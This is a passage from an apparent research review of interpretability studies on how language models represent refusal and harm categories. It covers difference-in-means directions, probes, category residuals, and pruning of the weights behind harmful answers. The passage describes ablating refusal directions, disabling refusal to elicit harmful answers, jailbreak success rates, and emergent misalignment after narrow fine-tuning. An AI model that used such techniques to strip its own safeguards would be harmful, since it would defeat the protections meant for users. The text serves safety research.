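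Separate mechanisms would produce this pattern, which the tests of Joad and colleagues' individual directions in Gemma did not show. But the evidence is stronger for the harm features than for the others. The refusal rates came from a program that looks for certain phrases. When Khindkar and Povarova had a language model judge how far each answer complied, on a scale from 0 to 5, removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85. Removing the other features raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20, which could be chance. Gemma had mostly switched from formally declining those questions to deflecting them.

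They then added the harm direction while Gemma responded to questions about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the questions, but its refusals now mentioned danger and illegality. Words and phrases from their list of safety language rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise comes from more formulaic wording. Adding the direction for questions about the model while Gemma responded to harmful requests changed the wording much less. The harm direction apparently carries information about how to phrase a refusal as well as whether to refuse.

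Khindkar and Povarova favour the explanation that Gemma refuses through two separate circuits, rather than through two detectors that feed one refusal mechanism, because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths. But at layer 31 of 42, removing the harm features also made Gemma more willing to answer questions about itself. That would fit two signals that start separate and later converge, which the circuit tracing by Cheng and colleagues makes plausible. Khindkar and Povarova tested only three layers, so either explanation remains possible.

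### Giving each type its own baseline

Both studies compared each type of refusal with the same harmless prompts, which can make the directions for different types overlap even if the types have nothing related to refusal in common. Suppose that refused prompts of every type differ from the harmless ones by 3 units in something unrelated to refusal, such as writing style, and that each type also differs by 3 units along an axis of its own. The directions for two types would then be (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 3), with a cosine similarity of 9/18, or 0.5. This is in the typical range that Joad and colleagues found, but here it comes entirely from the way the harmless prompts differ from all the refused ones.

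Khindkar and Povarova also checked whether the harmless baseline had made the two types look more distinct than they are. They trained a classifier to tell harmful requests directly from questions about the model, and it classified every held-out prompt correctly. On its scale, the harmful requests averaged +81, the questions about the model −78, and ordinary questions about +3. This shows that the two kinds of prompt differ whatever the baseline, but not how much of the overlap of 0.252 is genuine. The classifier may also have learned to separate the prompts by subject, since one set is about weapons and drugs and the other is about system prompts.

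*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a better design. It compared safety refusals with refusals that amount to "I don't know", and gave each its own harmless control, which changes the prompt as little as possible while making the request answerable. There are 213 sets of four prompts, and the prompts in each set share a topic and format. One template asks how to find someone's phone number. The target can be fictional, so that no answer exists, or real and sensitive, so that the model shouldn't answer.

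In three models and a retrained version of each, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The overlap therefore doesn't come only from shared harmless prompts. These similarities are also higher than most of those Joad and colleagues found between safety refusals and other refusals, perhaps because matching the prompts removed differences in topic and style. Matching may also have inflated the similarities, because the 20 topics include fraud, malware and weapons, so a request about something fictional may still sound harmful. Son and colleagues also kept only sets in which all six models refused both prompts and answered both controls, which leaves out borderline cases.

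Directions with a similarity of 0.75 can still differ. The part of each direction outside the common line was 0.32 to 0.39 times the direction's full length. Son and colleagues found that the two types of refusal differed in this part mostly in the final layers, where safety refusals favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They propose that the model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. Their steering results fit this, though the effect varied a lot between models and was smallest in Gemma.

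Their probes also show that labels for one type of refusal can be more useful than labels for another. A probe trained on safety refusals and their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on "I don't know" refusals. A probe trained on "I don't know" refusals and their controls was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. Safety refusals are harder to classify, since even probes trained on them reached only 82% to 86% on held-out examples, but that explains only some of the gap. A high cosine similarity between the directions for two types of refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on one type will work on the other.

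### What the decision to refuse draws on

Refusals could also differ in the information that triggers them. Reblitz-Richardson examined this with the OLMo 3 experiment that swapped moral content between the requests in 42 matched pairs. The requests in each pair had similar wording but different purposes, such as planning to embezzle an employer's funds and planning to handle them honestly. The measure was the share of a full swap's effect that the partial swap reproduced.

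| Size of the swapped slice (directions) | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

A harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, so the rest of the moral content added nothing measurable. OLMo 3 can evidently represent that a request is wrong in ways that have little influence on whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson found the levelling-off in both batches of pairs tested. However, the interval for a direct estimate of the gap between the two measures included zero, so the contrast is less certain than it appears in the table. OLMo 3 also refused only about 17% of the requests with the worst intent in a small test.

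Results differed in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the moral content reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, compared with 0.59 for a harm direction alone. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy at moral judgement from 0.75 to 0.60, while ablating random directions had almost no effect. Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between, at 0.54 for refusal, but the result was inconclusive because it came from only 19 pairs. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson had only correlational evidence, which linked refusal more strongly to harm than to other moral content.

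Training history may explain some of this variety. In OLMo 3, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the refusal direction in the chat model. This fits poorly with Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models already contain the refusal direction, and suggests that safety training can build a largely new one. The four models differ in size, developer and training method, so it is not yet clear which of these matters.

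### Kinds of harm

These experiments give good evidence that refusals over danger, ignorance and confusion involve several mechanisms. They give much less evidence about whether a model refuses fraud and hate speech through separate mechanisms. The clearest hints, from Joad and colleagues, suggest a shared mechanism. In Gemma, the directions for crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics had cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.92 with one another, and ablating one safety direction removed every refusal in all three sets.

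The similarities are probably somewhat inflated because the three sets come from one dataset and share the same harmless prompts. The sets are also broad, so averaging over all crime prompts could hide a distinct signal for malware. Khindkar and Povarova put weapons, drugs, fraud and stalking into a single set of ten prompts, and Son and colleagues averaged over all 20 of their topics. Neither design could have detected a separate refusal mechanism for each harm category.

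## Comparing the internal signals of different harm categories

The comparisons so far all concern refusal, the model's last step before it answers. Harm categories could still have separate signals at an earlier step, where the model represents what a request would do, even if they all lead to the same refusal. To test this, researchers first have to measure the harm signal separately from the refusal signal.

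### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signals for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens of the prompt. Chat templates add a few fixed tokens after the user's message. Models refused far fewer harmful instructions without these tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms there. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

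Harm and refusal usually occur together, so telling their signals apart requires harmful instructions that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the instruction, activations for answered harmful instructions were closer to those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless instructions that the model answered. Refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. Activations therefore seem to group by harm at the end of the instruction and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt.

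Another possible explanation is that the model answers a harmful instruction because it has wrongly classified the instruction as harmless by the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this by computing a difference-in-means direction at each position and steering with it. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers couldn't tell the two apart from refusals alone. They then put the instruction inside a question asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

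Zhao and colleagues tested the harm and refusal directions in a setup where "No" means that a request is safe and "Certainly" means that it is harmful. For a request to bake a cake, the model normally replies "No". Adding the harm direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model normally replies "Certainly", and either subtracting the harm direction or adding the refusal direction could change this to "No". The harm direction therefore changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction pushes the model towards words of refusal, even where "No" means that the request is safe.

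The harm signal also remains when refusal fails or is removed. Zhao and colleagues used it to classify prompts that had got past the model's refusals. On Qwen 2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-style jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested harm detectors on ordinary chat models and on copies from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. The detectors' AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, differed by at most 0.003 between the two.

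The angle between the two directions depends on the model and the layer. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions in Llama 3.1 8B were close around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. They found a similar structure in five model families.

The angle between two directions is weaker evidence than the question about harm, because the angle can also change with how activations are read. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer in two ways, once using only the last token and once taking each activation dimension's largest value across the prompt. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. They might reflect two signals or the same signal read in two ways.

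*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that harm directions varied more across categories than refusal directions did. This would explain why Joad and colleagues extracted nearly the same refusal direction for crime and hate speech. Similar refusal directions therefore don't show that a model represents different kinds of harm in the same way.

### Fifty-five probes and one line

Shah and colleagues have the strongest evidence that the harm signal is nearly a single direction. They trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, which are the subcategories of CategoricalHarmfulQA (CatQA), a set of harmful questions in 11 categories of five subcategories each. Each probe learned to separate ten of these questions from ten prompts in Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The probes used the output of each layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens, because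 they did slightly better there than on the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged about 0.90 accuracy and about 0.97 AUROC on held-out data.

These scores may be unreliable because the data for each probe came from only 20 prompts. Either the test set contained about two prompts, or tokens from the same prompt appeared in both the training and test data.

They then stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and split it into perpendicular components, each accounting for part of the vectors' total squared length, which they call energy. The effective rank at 95%, meaning the number of components needed to reach 95% of the energy, was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Results for Qwen 2 7B were similar, but its effective rank was 1 only at lower energy thresholds.

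If harm lay along a single direction, removing that direction should leave nothing to detect. For each subcategory, the researchers removed the first probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were almost as good, averaging 0.87 accuracy and 0.96 AUROC. Their directions also clustered, though less tightly: no layer had an effective rank of 1 at 95% of the energy, but all did at 84%. So the probes found a second common direction at right angles to the first.

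Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on four chat models and got a different result. After removal and refitting, AUROC fell to an average of 0.598 when the detector read the largest values across the prompt, and to 0.780 when it read the last token. Llorente-Saguer removed a different direction, the difference in means, which leaves the harmful and harmless training prompts with the same average activation. A probe's weights rarely point exactly along that direction, so removing them leaves some of the difference for the next probe to find. The models were also much smaller, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

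The probes did much worse on new data. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 into one detector that takes the highest score from any probe, and tested it on 100 harmful prompts from the benchmark HarmBench and 100 school maths problems. Accuracy averaged 0.65 across layers, where guessing gives 0.50. The detector usually classified the maths problems as safe, but in the early and late layers it also classified many harmful prompts as safe. It missed even more harmful prompts in Qwen 2. The detector should seldom miss harm when any of 55 probes can flag it, so the probes had probably learned something narrower than harm in general.

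The interventions are hard to interpret. Removing the main direction and removing all 55 directions each moved Llama's share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 0.89 to 0.91. Shah and colleagues take the match as evidence for a single direction, but neither intervention had much effect. Steering along the main direction cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, from 0.94 to 0.50 in Llama. In Qwen 2, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering.

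### How alike must the probes be?

Shah and colleagues report energy shares, while most other studies report cosine similarities. A simple case connects the two. Take K directions of length 1 and suppose that every pair has the same cosine similarity, ρ. A table of all their similarities has 1 on the diagonal and ρ everywhere else, so each row adds up to 1 + (K − 1)ρ. That sum is the energy of the component that all the directions share, and the total energy is K, so

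largest component's share of the energy = (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

| Cosine similarity between every pair (ρ) | Share with 11 directions | Share with 55 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With 55 directions, a share of 0.95 requires a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between any two probes, which is an angle of only 18 degrees. A similarity of 0.5, typical of the types of refusal in the previous section, would give a share of 0.51. The part that two directions have in common is more than four times as long as the part unique to each when the similarity is 0.95, and the two parts are equally long when it is 0.5.

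The formula is idealized. Real pairs of probes differ in similarity, and Shah and colleagues did not rescale their probes to the same length, so a probe with large weights counts for more. Unequal lengths are unlikely to explain the whole result, though. If 54 probes were at right angles to one another and one long probe supplied the main component, the long probe would have to be about 32 times as long as the others (32² is roughly 19 × 54). Smaller differences in length could still make the probes look somewhat more alike than they are.

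### What separates the harmful prompts from the safe ones

The 55 probes could be so similar because the model has one harm direction, or because CatQA questions differ from Alpaca instructions in ways unrelated to harm, such as style, length or format.

The baseline problem from the previous section could be large enough to matter here. Suppose that every subcategory's direction has a shared harm part and a part of its own, each 1 unit long. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If all the harmful questions also differ in style from the safe instructions by 4 units, the squared length of the common part rises from 1 to 17, and the similarity becomes 17/18, or 0.94. A style difference of that size would make moderately related harms look like a single direction.

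Differences like this do occur. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, all end in a full stop, while Alpaca prompts almost never do. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before measuring anything. Shah and colleagues didn't use AdvBench, but they also drew their harmful and harmless prompts from different sources.

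Maruyama and Pace (2026) ran a more direct test in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, following OLMo 3 7B through 39 snapshots of its training, starting with random weights. They contrasted prompts from seven harm categories, with up to 1,000 training prompts each, with Alpaca prompts. Detectors already scored very high on the untrained model, which had learned nothing about harm. After a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early scores for some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores started near chance and rose with training only when the harmless prompts were cleaned-up versions of the harmful ones.

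Even before training, the directions for drug crime, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were fairly close together, those for privacy violations were furthest away, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between. Part of this pattern must come from the words in the prompts, since random weights can't encode any meaning. The pattern changed most in early pretraining and then remained stable, except that the privacy and hate speech directions moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction during instruction tuning.

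The seven directions stayed separate even though they all used the same kind of harmless contrast. So comparing against general instructions doesn't always produce a single direction. Shah and colleagues' much smaller samples may also matter, because any oddity in their ten safe prompts would affect all 55 probes.

CatQA's taxonomy is another reason to doubt that the direction the category probes share represents harm. One category is tailored financial advice, which includes tax planning and retirement planning. Another is political campaigning, which includes lobbying and activism. A company might have reasons to restrict these topics, but they are hardly harms. If the tax planning probe points in almost the same direction as the weapons probe, that direction most likely reflects how both sets of questions differ from Alpaca.

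Shah and colleagues also list the ten highest-scoring words for several probes on a separate set of 300 prompts. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". When the researchers grouped the probes by similarity, the groups matched CatQA's 11 categories no better than chance. The small differences between the probes therefore seem to reflect noise more than kinds of harm.

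### Matched pairs and category residuals

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong et al., 2026) uses the same taxonomy but controls for topic and wording. Each harmful prompt has a harmless partner in nearly the same words. For example, one prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and its partner asks the same about heirloom tomatoes. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. They collected 100 pairs for each of the 11 categories, plus another 100 pooled across all of them.

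They read activations at the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found the harm signal. Difference-in-means on a category's pairs gives that category's harm direction, v_c. The same calculation on the pooled pairs gives the shared harm direction, g, or ĝ once it has length 1. The category residual is what remains of the category's direction after removing the shared part:

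category residual = v_c − (v_c · ĝ) ĝ

In the toy model from the first section, the fraud direction was (6, 2), the malware direction was (0, 6) and the pooled direction was (0.6, 0.8). The fraud direction has a reading of 6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.2 on the pooled direction. Subtracting 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves a residual of (2.88, −2.16), which is at right angles to the pooled direction. The same calculation for malware gives a residual of (−2.88, 2.16).

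The two toy residuals are exact opposites because the pooled direction is the average of the two categories' directions. With 11 categories, the residuals should likewise add up to about zero, but not exactly, because Park and colleagues drew the pooled pairs separately. If some residuals push a model towards judging a prompt harmful, others probably push it away from that judgment.

#### Effects on judged harm

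To test whether the residuals carry any harm signal, they reused the question about whether a prompt could cause harm, this time with harmless instructions. They added one category's residual to the activations on the instruction's tokens and counted how often the answer changed to "Certainly".

The residuals for adult content and for the combined category of hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. The order was nearly the same in every model. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen.

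Such close agreement between models from three developers is unlikely to be noise. It suggests that the models represent the harm of hate speech and sexual content partly in the residual, while for malware and fraud the shared direction carries nearly all of the harm signal and the residual mostly represents the topic. However, the models should already answer "No" to harmless instructions, so the test can only detect residuals that push towards harm. Some of the five categories with weak effects could have residuals that push away from it.

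#### Effects on refusal

They also added the residuals to ordinary harmless prompts and counted new refusals. The category rankings were less similar across models on this test, with rank correlations of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59 for the same three pairs of models. The adult content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

Within each model, residuals that raised judged harm also tended to cause refusals, but there were exceptions. In Qwen, the residual for hate and harassment raised the share of prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1.0% of prompts. The residual for illegal activity raised judged harm by just 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1%. The separation between harm and refusal therefore also appears within single categories. The refusal counts rely on a list of stock phrases, so they exclude refusals worded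 differently.

#### How this fits with a single line

Park and colleagues scaled every residual to the same length before adding it, whether it made up a tenth of its category's direction or half. The experiment therefore shows what the category-specific part can do, but not how large it is. A model whose 11 harm directions all had cosine similarities of 0.95 could in principle produce the same results, so these results don't directly contradict Shah and colleagues.

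Their pairs would allow a direct comparison, though. With all 11 matched directions scaled to length 1, their energy share would be near 0.95 if the model represents harm along nearly a single direction, and near 0.55 if the categories are only moderately related.

Matching also introduces biases. Each category has its own sample of harmless prompts, so random differences between samples make the directions look less alike, whereas a common set would make them look more alike. Choosing only pairs in which the model refused one prompt and answered the other makes the directions look more alike, because each may then include some of the same refusal signal. The first bias is probably small with 100 pairs per category, but the second is harder to judge.

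### Residuals that strengthen the shared direction

A category residual is at right angles to the shared harm direction, so adding it to an activation doesn't change the activation's projection onto that direction at the same layer. Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer, at the last token of a harmless instruction, and measured how closely the activations in all later layers aligned with the shared direction at those layers. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random directions did. The effect was usually largest when they intervened in the middle to later layers, and it grew with the strength of the intervention.

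Wollschläger and colleagues had seen a similar indirect effect between perpendicular refusal directions. Suppose the next layer adds half of the reading on a category's residual to the shared direction. Adding 2 units of the residual then leaves the shared reading unchanged at this layer and raises it by 1 unit at the next.

The shared harm direction in late layers may therefore partly summarize category signals from earlier layers. If so, harms would look alike in a study of late layers only and more distinct in a study of early layers, and both studies could be right about the same model. However, the strongest interventions were very large, at 0.6 times the length of the activation itself, so they are better evidence that this route exists than of how much a model uses it on ordinary prompts.

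### How much of the overlap is refusal

Overlap between harm categories can also come from the refusal signal. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this with five categories of request that models refuse: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive, and against policy. They built matched pairs for each category in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They represented each category by two directions instead of one and measured the overlap between each pair of categories on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

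At first, the overlaps between the categories' signals were high. The researchers then looked for the directions that best tracked whether the model preferred to refuse or comply, and removed two of them. The remaining overlaps ranged from low to high depending on the pair of categories. The researchers conclude that the shared decision to refuse or comply had made the categories look more alike than they were.

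Sharma and colleagues read activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues located refusal. Their results should therefore include a large shared refusal signal, and studies that read activations at the end of the instruction should have less of it. The overlaps also aren't directly comparable with cosine similarities, because Sharma and colleagues first subtracted each category's average difference. Their directions therefore describe how the pairs within a category vary around that average.

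Removing one category's directions still affected the others, often about as much as it affected the category itself. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the directions for deceptive or against-policy requests broadly affected the other categories, while removing those for harmful or sexual requests had more local effects. Overlap alone predicted these effects poorly. The stronger effects came mainly from categories that both overlapped with the affected category and lay close to the refuse-or-comply signal.

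### Harm signals that appear at different depths

Most of these comparisons use the same layer for every category. But *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the harm signal appears at different depths for different categories. The table shows the average layer where it appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and in OLMo 2 7B. It also shows how steadily the signal rose from layer to layer, on an index where harmless prompts scored 0.49 and 0.48.

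| Harm category | First layer, Llama 8B | First layer, OLMo 2 7B | Steadiness, Llama 8B | Steadiness, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 9.1 | 8.7 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cyberattacks | 11.3 | 10.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The signals for violence, hate speech, cyberattacks and sexual content appear within a few layers of one another, and in the same order in both models. The signal for social stereotypes appears much later and is barely steadier than the signal for harmless prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* attributes this to the use of a single direction, which may be too simple for harms that are diffuse and depend on culture.

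Comparing categories at one middle layer could therefore make a signal that appears late look like a separate one. Maruyama and Pace read every category's signal at layer 15 of OLMo 3, where discrimination was only loosely aligned with general harm. In the related OLMo 2, the signal for stereotypes doesn't appear until around layer 21. The categories might look more alike a few layers later, or discrimination might really have a separate signal.

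Sparse autoencoders also suggest both general and specific signals. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes a feature at layer 24 that responds to almost every harm category, from drug purchases and crypto scams to self-harm. Another feature at the same layer responds to fraud and institutional harm and overlaps heavily with the general one. Features in earlier layers tend to represent concrete harms, and those in later layers more abstract ones. Researchers name such features based on the prompts that activate them, so the names have the same weakness as those in Joad and colleagues' study. Still, a broad feature alongside narrower ones would be expected if a model represents harm as a shared direction plus category residuals.

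## Which weights produce harmful answers

The comparisons of harm categories so far have read or changed activations, which a model computes anew for each prompt. Weights stay the same across prompts and determine how the model turns one activation into the next. Experiments on weights can address a model's ability to write harmful answers, rather than its ability to recognize harmful requests. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that models need to write harmful answers of any kind. They pruned small groups of weights, meaning they set them to zero, and measured which abilities the models lost.

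### Scoring each weight

They started from 412 harmful requests in AdvBench, and used a copy of each model with its refusals disabled to generate answers. For each answer they computed the loss, −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model finds the answer likely. Each weight w then gets a score:

score = w × (slope of the loss as w increases)

Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of this score. If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore help produce harmful answers, while those with positive scores hold them back. Orgad and colleagues pruned only weights with strongly negative scores.

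Many of those weights also help a model write ordinary text. To protect them, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 general instructions and answers from Alpaca. This time they ignored the sign, because a weight that matters for ordinary tasks is worth keeping whichever way it pushes. They pruned the difference between the two lists:

pruned weights = (top q% for harmful answers) − (top p% for ordinary tasks)

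The protected list was at least ten times as long as the harmful one. About 0.0005% of all weights remained, or roughly 40,000 of the 8 billion in Llama 3.1 8B.

### What the models lost

The researchers pruned Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They rated answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives a score near 1 only when an answer is specific and useful to the person asking. Because these models normally refuse harmful requests, the researchers used published jailbreaks, and in the hardest test they also disabled the refusal mechanism.

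On AdvBench requests held back for validation, pruning cut the harm score in the hardest test by 92% to 97% and lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 10 percentage points. These are the best results from a sweep of pruning settings. The effect was smaller on 150 requests from another benchmark, HEx-PHI. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and after pruning the 14B Qwen scored 0.13 and the 32B Qwen scored 0.46. Pruning therefore removed much of the ability to write harmful answers, but two of the three models still showed a good deal of it in the hardest test.

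Pruning mostly preserved general ability. With the settings the researchers chose for their main tests, trivia accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the 14B Qwen. Responses to harmless requests close to a harmful topic worsened more. Pruned Llama refused 70% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2%, while the Qwen models usually answered but often apologized first.

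The researchers ran three controls. Pruning random weights of similar size, in the same numbers from each part of the model, had almost no effect. Pruning the next-ranked weights while keeping the top ones also reduced harmful answers, but by less, so the top-ranked set has no sharp boundary. When the researchers pruned weights selected using answers to trivia questions, factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers declined together, which suggests that the method can't isolate every ability.

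Some pruned models had low harm scores but repeated a phrase in a loop or wrote meaningless characters instead of refusing sensibly. In a lab talk, Orgad (2026) explained that the 14B Qwen produced only gibberish on harmful requests but stayed coherent on others. That is why its reductions in harm score look larger than those of the 32B model, which stayed more coherent.

### From one harm category to another

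Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms share these weights by selecting weights with one harm category and evaluating the pruned model on another. Requests that fit both categories would spoil this test, as would happen with malware and privacy if a request asked for malware that steals personal data. The researchers therefore used a language model to label each AdvBench request with every category it fits. For each pair of categories, they kept only requests that fit the pruning category but not the test category, then checked the selection by hand. They took the test requests from HEx-PHI and removed any that also fit the pruning category. They ran only pairs that left at least 50 requests for pruning, so they could not test every combination.

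In all three models, pruning weights selected from requests in any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the other categories tested. In Llama, for instance, pruning weights selected from malware requests reduced harmful answers about adult content, hate speech and physical harm.

The researchers then measured how far the sets of weights overlap, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 1,000 weights that share 200 have an index of 200/1,800, or 0.11. Sets from two different harm categories consistently overlapped more than a harm set did with a set selected from trivia answers. The harm and trivia sets had almost no weights in common.

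Even with this control, two harm sets might overlap partly because the answers have a similar form. Trivia questions ask for a fact, whereas many AdvBench requests ask for instructions or a piece of writing. Protecting the weights that matter for Alpaca tasks should remove some of this effect. A stricter control would use harmless answers with the same length and layout as the harmful ones.

The transfer between categories is also consistent with some weights serving only one category. Suppose that answers about fraud need two groups of weights, A and S, and answers about malware need B and S. Pruning the weights found from fraud removes A and S. Answers about malware then fail because S is gone, even though B is intact. The experiment is strong evidence for a shared group like S, but it gives little information about the size of A and B.

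### Bad advice uses other weights

The team ran a similar experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports as training data. For each kind, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples, collected its answers to 1,000 further prompts, and used those answers to select weights. They pruned these weights from the original model, then trained the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

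The pruned models learned to give the bad advice as strongly as unpruned models with the same training, but they misbehaved on unrelated questions much less often. Pruning weights selected using a different kind of advice worked about as well in most cases, and pruning random weights didn't help.

However, pruning the weights selected from answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Giving bad advice in reply to an innocent question and answering a harmful request seem to depend on largely different weights. The "unified mechanism" in the paper's title therefore seems to cover many categories of harmful request, but not every kind of harmful behaviour.

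### When the weights become separable

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in a small set of weights. Their best evidence comes from six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, saved at successive stages of training. The table shows the largest cut in harm score that pruning achieved at each stage while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 10 points.

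| Training stage | Cut in harm score, refusal mechanism intact | Cut in harm score, refusal mechanism disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 55% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 78% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimization (learning which of two answers is better) | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

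After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seems to have worked mainly by making the model refuse more, because most of the effect disappeared once the researchers disabled refusal. After preference optimization, most of the effect remained even with refusal disabled. An allowance of ten points is generous for a model whose trivia accuracy was between 33% and 45%, but the contrast also holds with an allowance of five points, where the cuts with refusal disabled were 39%, 83% and 73% for the last three stages.

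Other models mostly fit this account. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, reached only 40% with refusal disabled. The 14B Qwen fits less well, because even its pretrained version reached 97% with refusal intact. That version already refused many requests, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included examples of safe behaviour. They acknowledge that isolating the cause would take a controlled experiment, since each stage of OLMo's training changes many things at once.

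Maruyama and Pace found that the arrangement of the same model's harm directions was mostly settled after early pretraining. The model therefore seems to form its signals for kinds of harm well before the weights that produce harmful answers become separable.

### Recognizing and explaining harm

To see whether pruning also removed the models' understanding of harm, the researchers asked pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. Llama still identified essentially all the harmful requests, but it also labelled 32% of the harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%. The 14B Qwen identified 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%, and wrongly labelled 8% of harmless ones as harmful. A language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and the average rating fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen.

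Orgad and colleagues describe these abilities as nearly intact. That is accurate for spotting harmful requests, but too strong for the explanations and for Llama's judgement of harmless requests. The pruned models could still give explanations, but they had become so quick to refuse that they rejected almost every request for one until the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer.

The researchers also selected weights for refusing, explaining and detecting harm. These sets and the set for writing harmful answers barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. The weights for refusing and for writing harmful answers are also spread differently across layers. Pruning refusal weights in just five to seven neighbouring layers disabled refusal as much as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful answers, matching the effect of full pruning required pruning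 half of the layers in Llama, and in the Qwen models no block of half the layers was enough. A mechanism that many harms share can therefore still extend through much of the network.

### The case against a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, looking for a linear subspace (a region spanned by a limited number of directions) that holds only safety.

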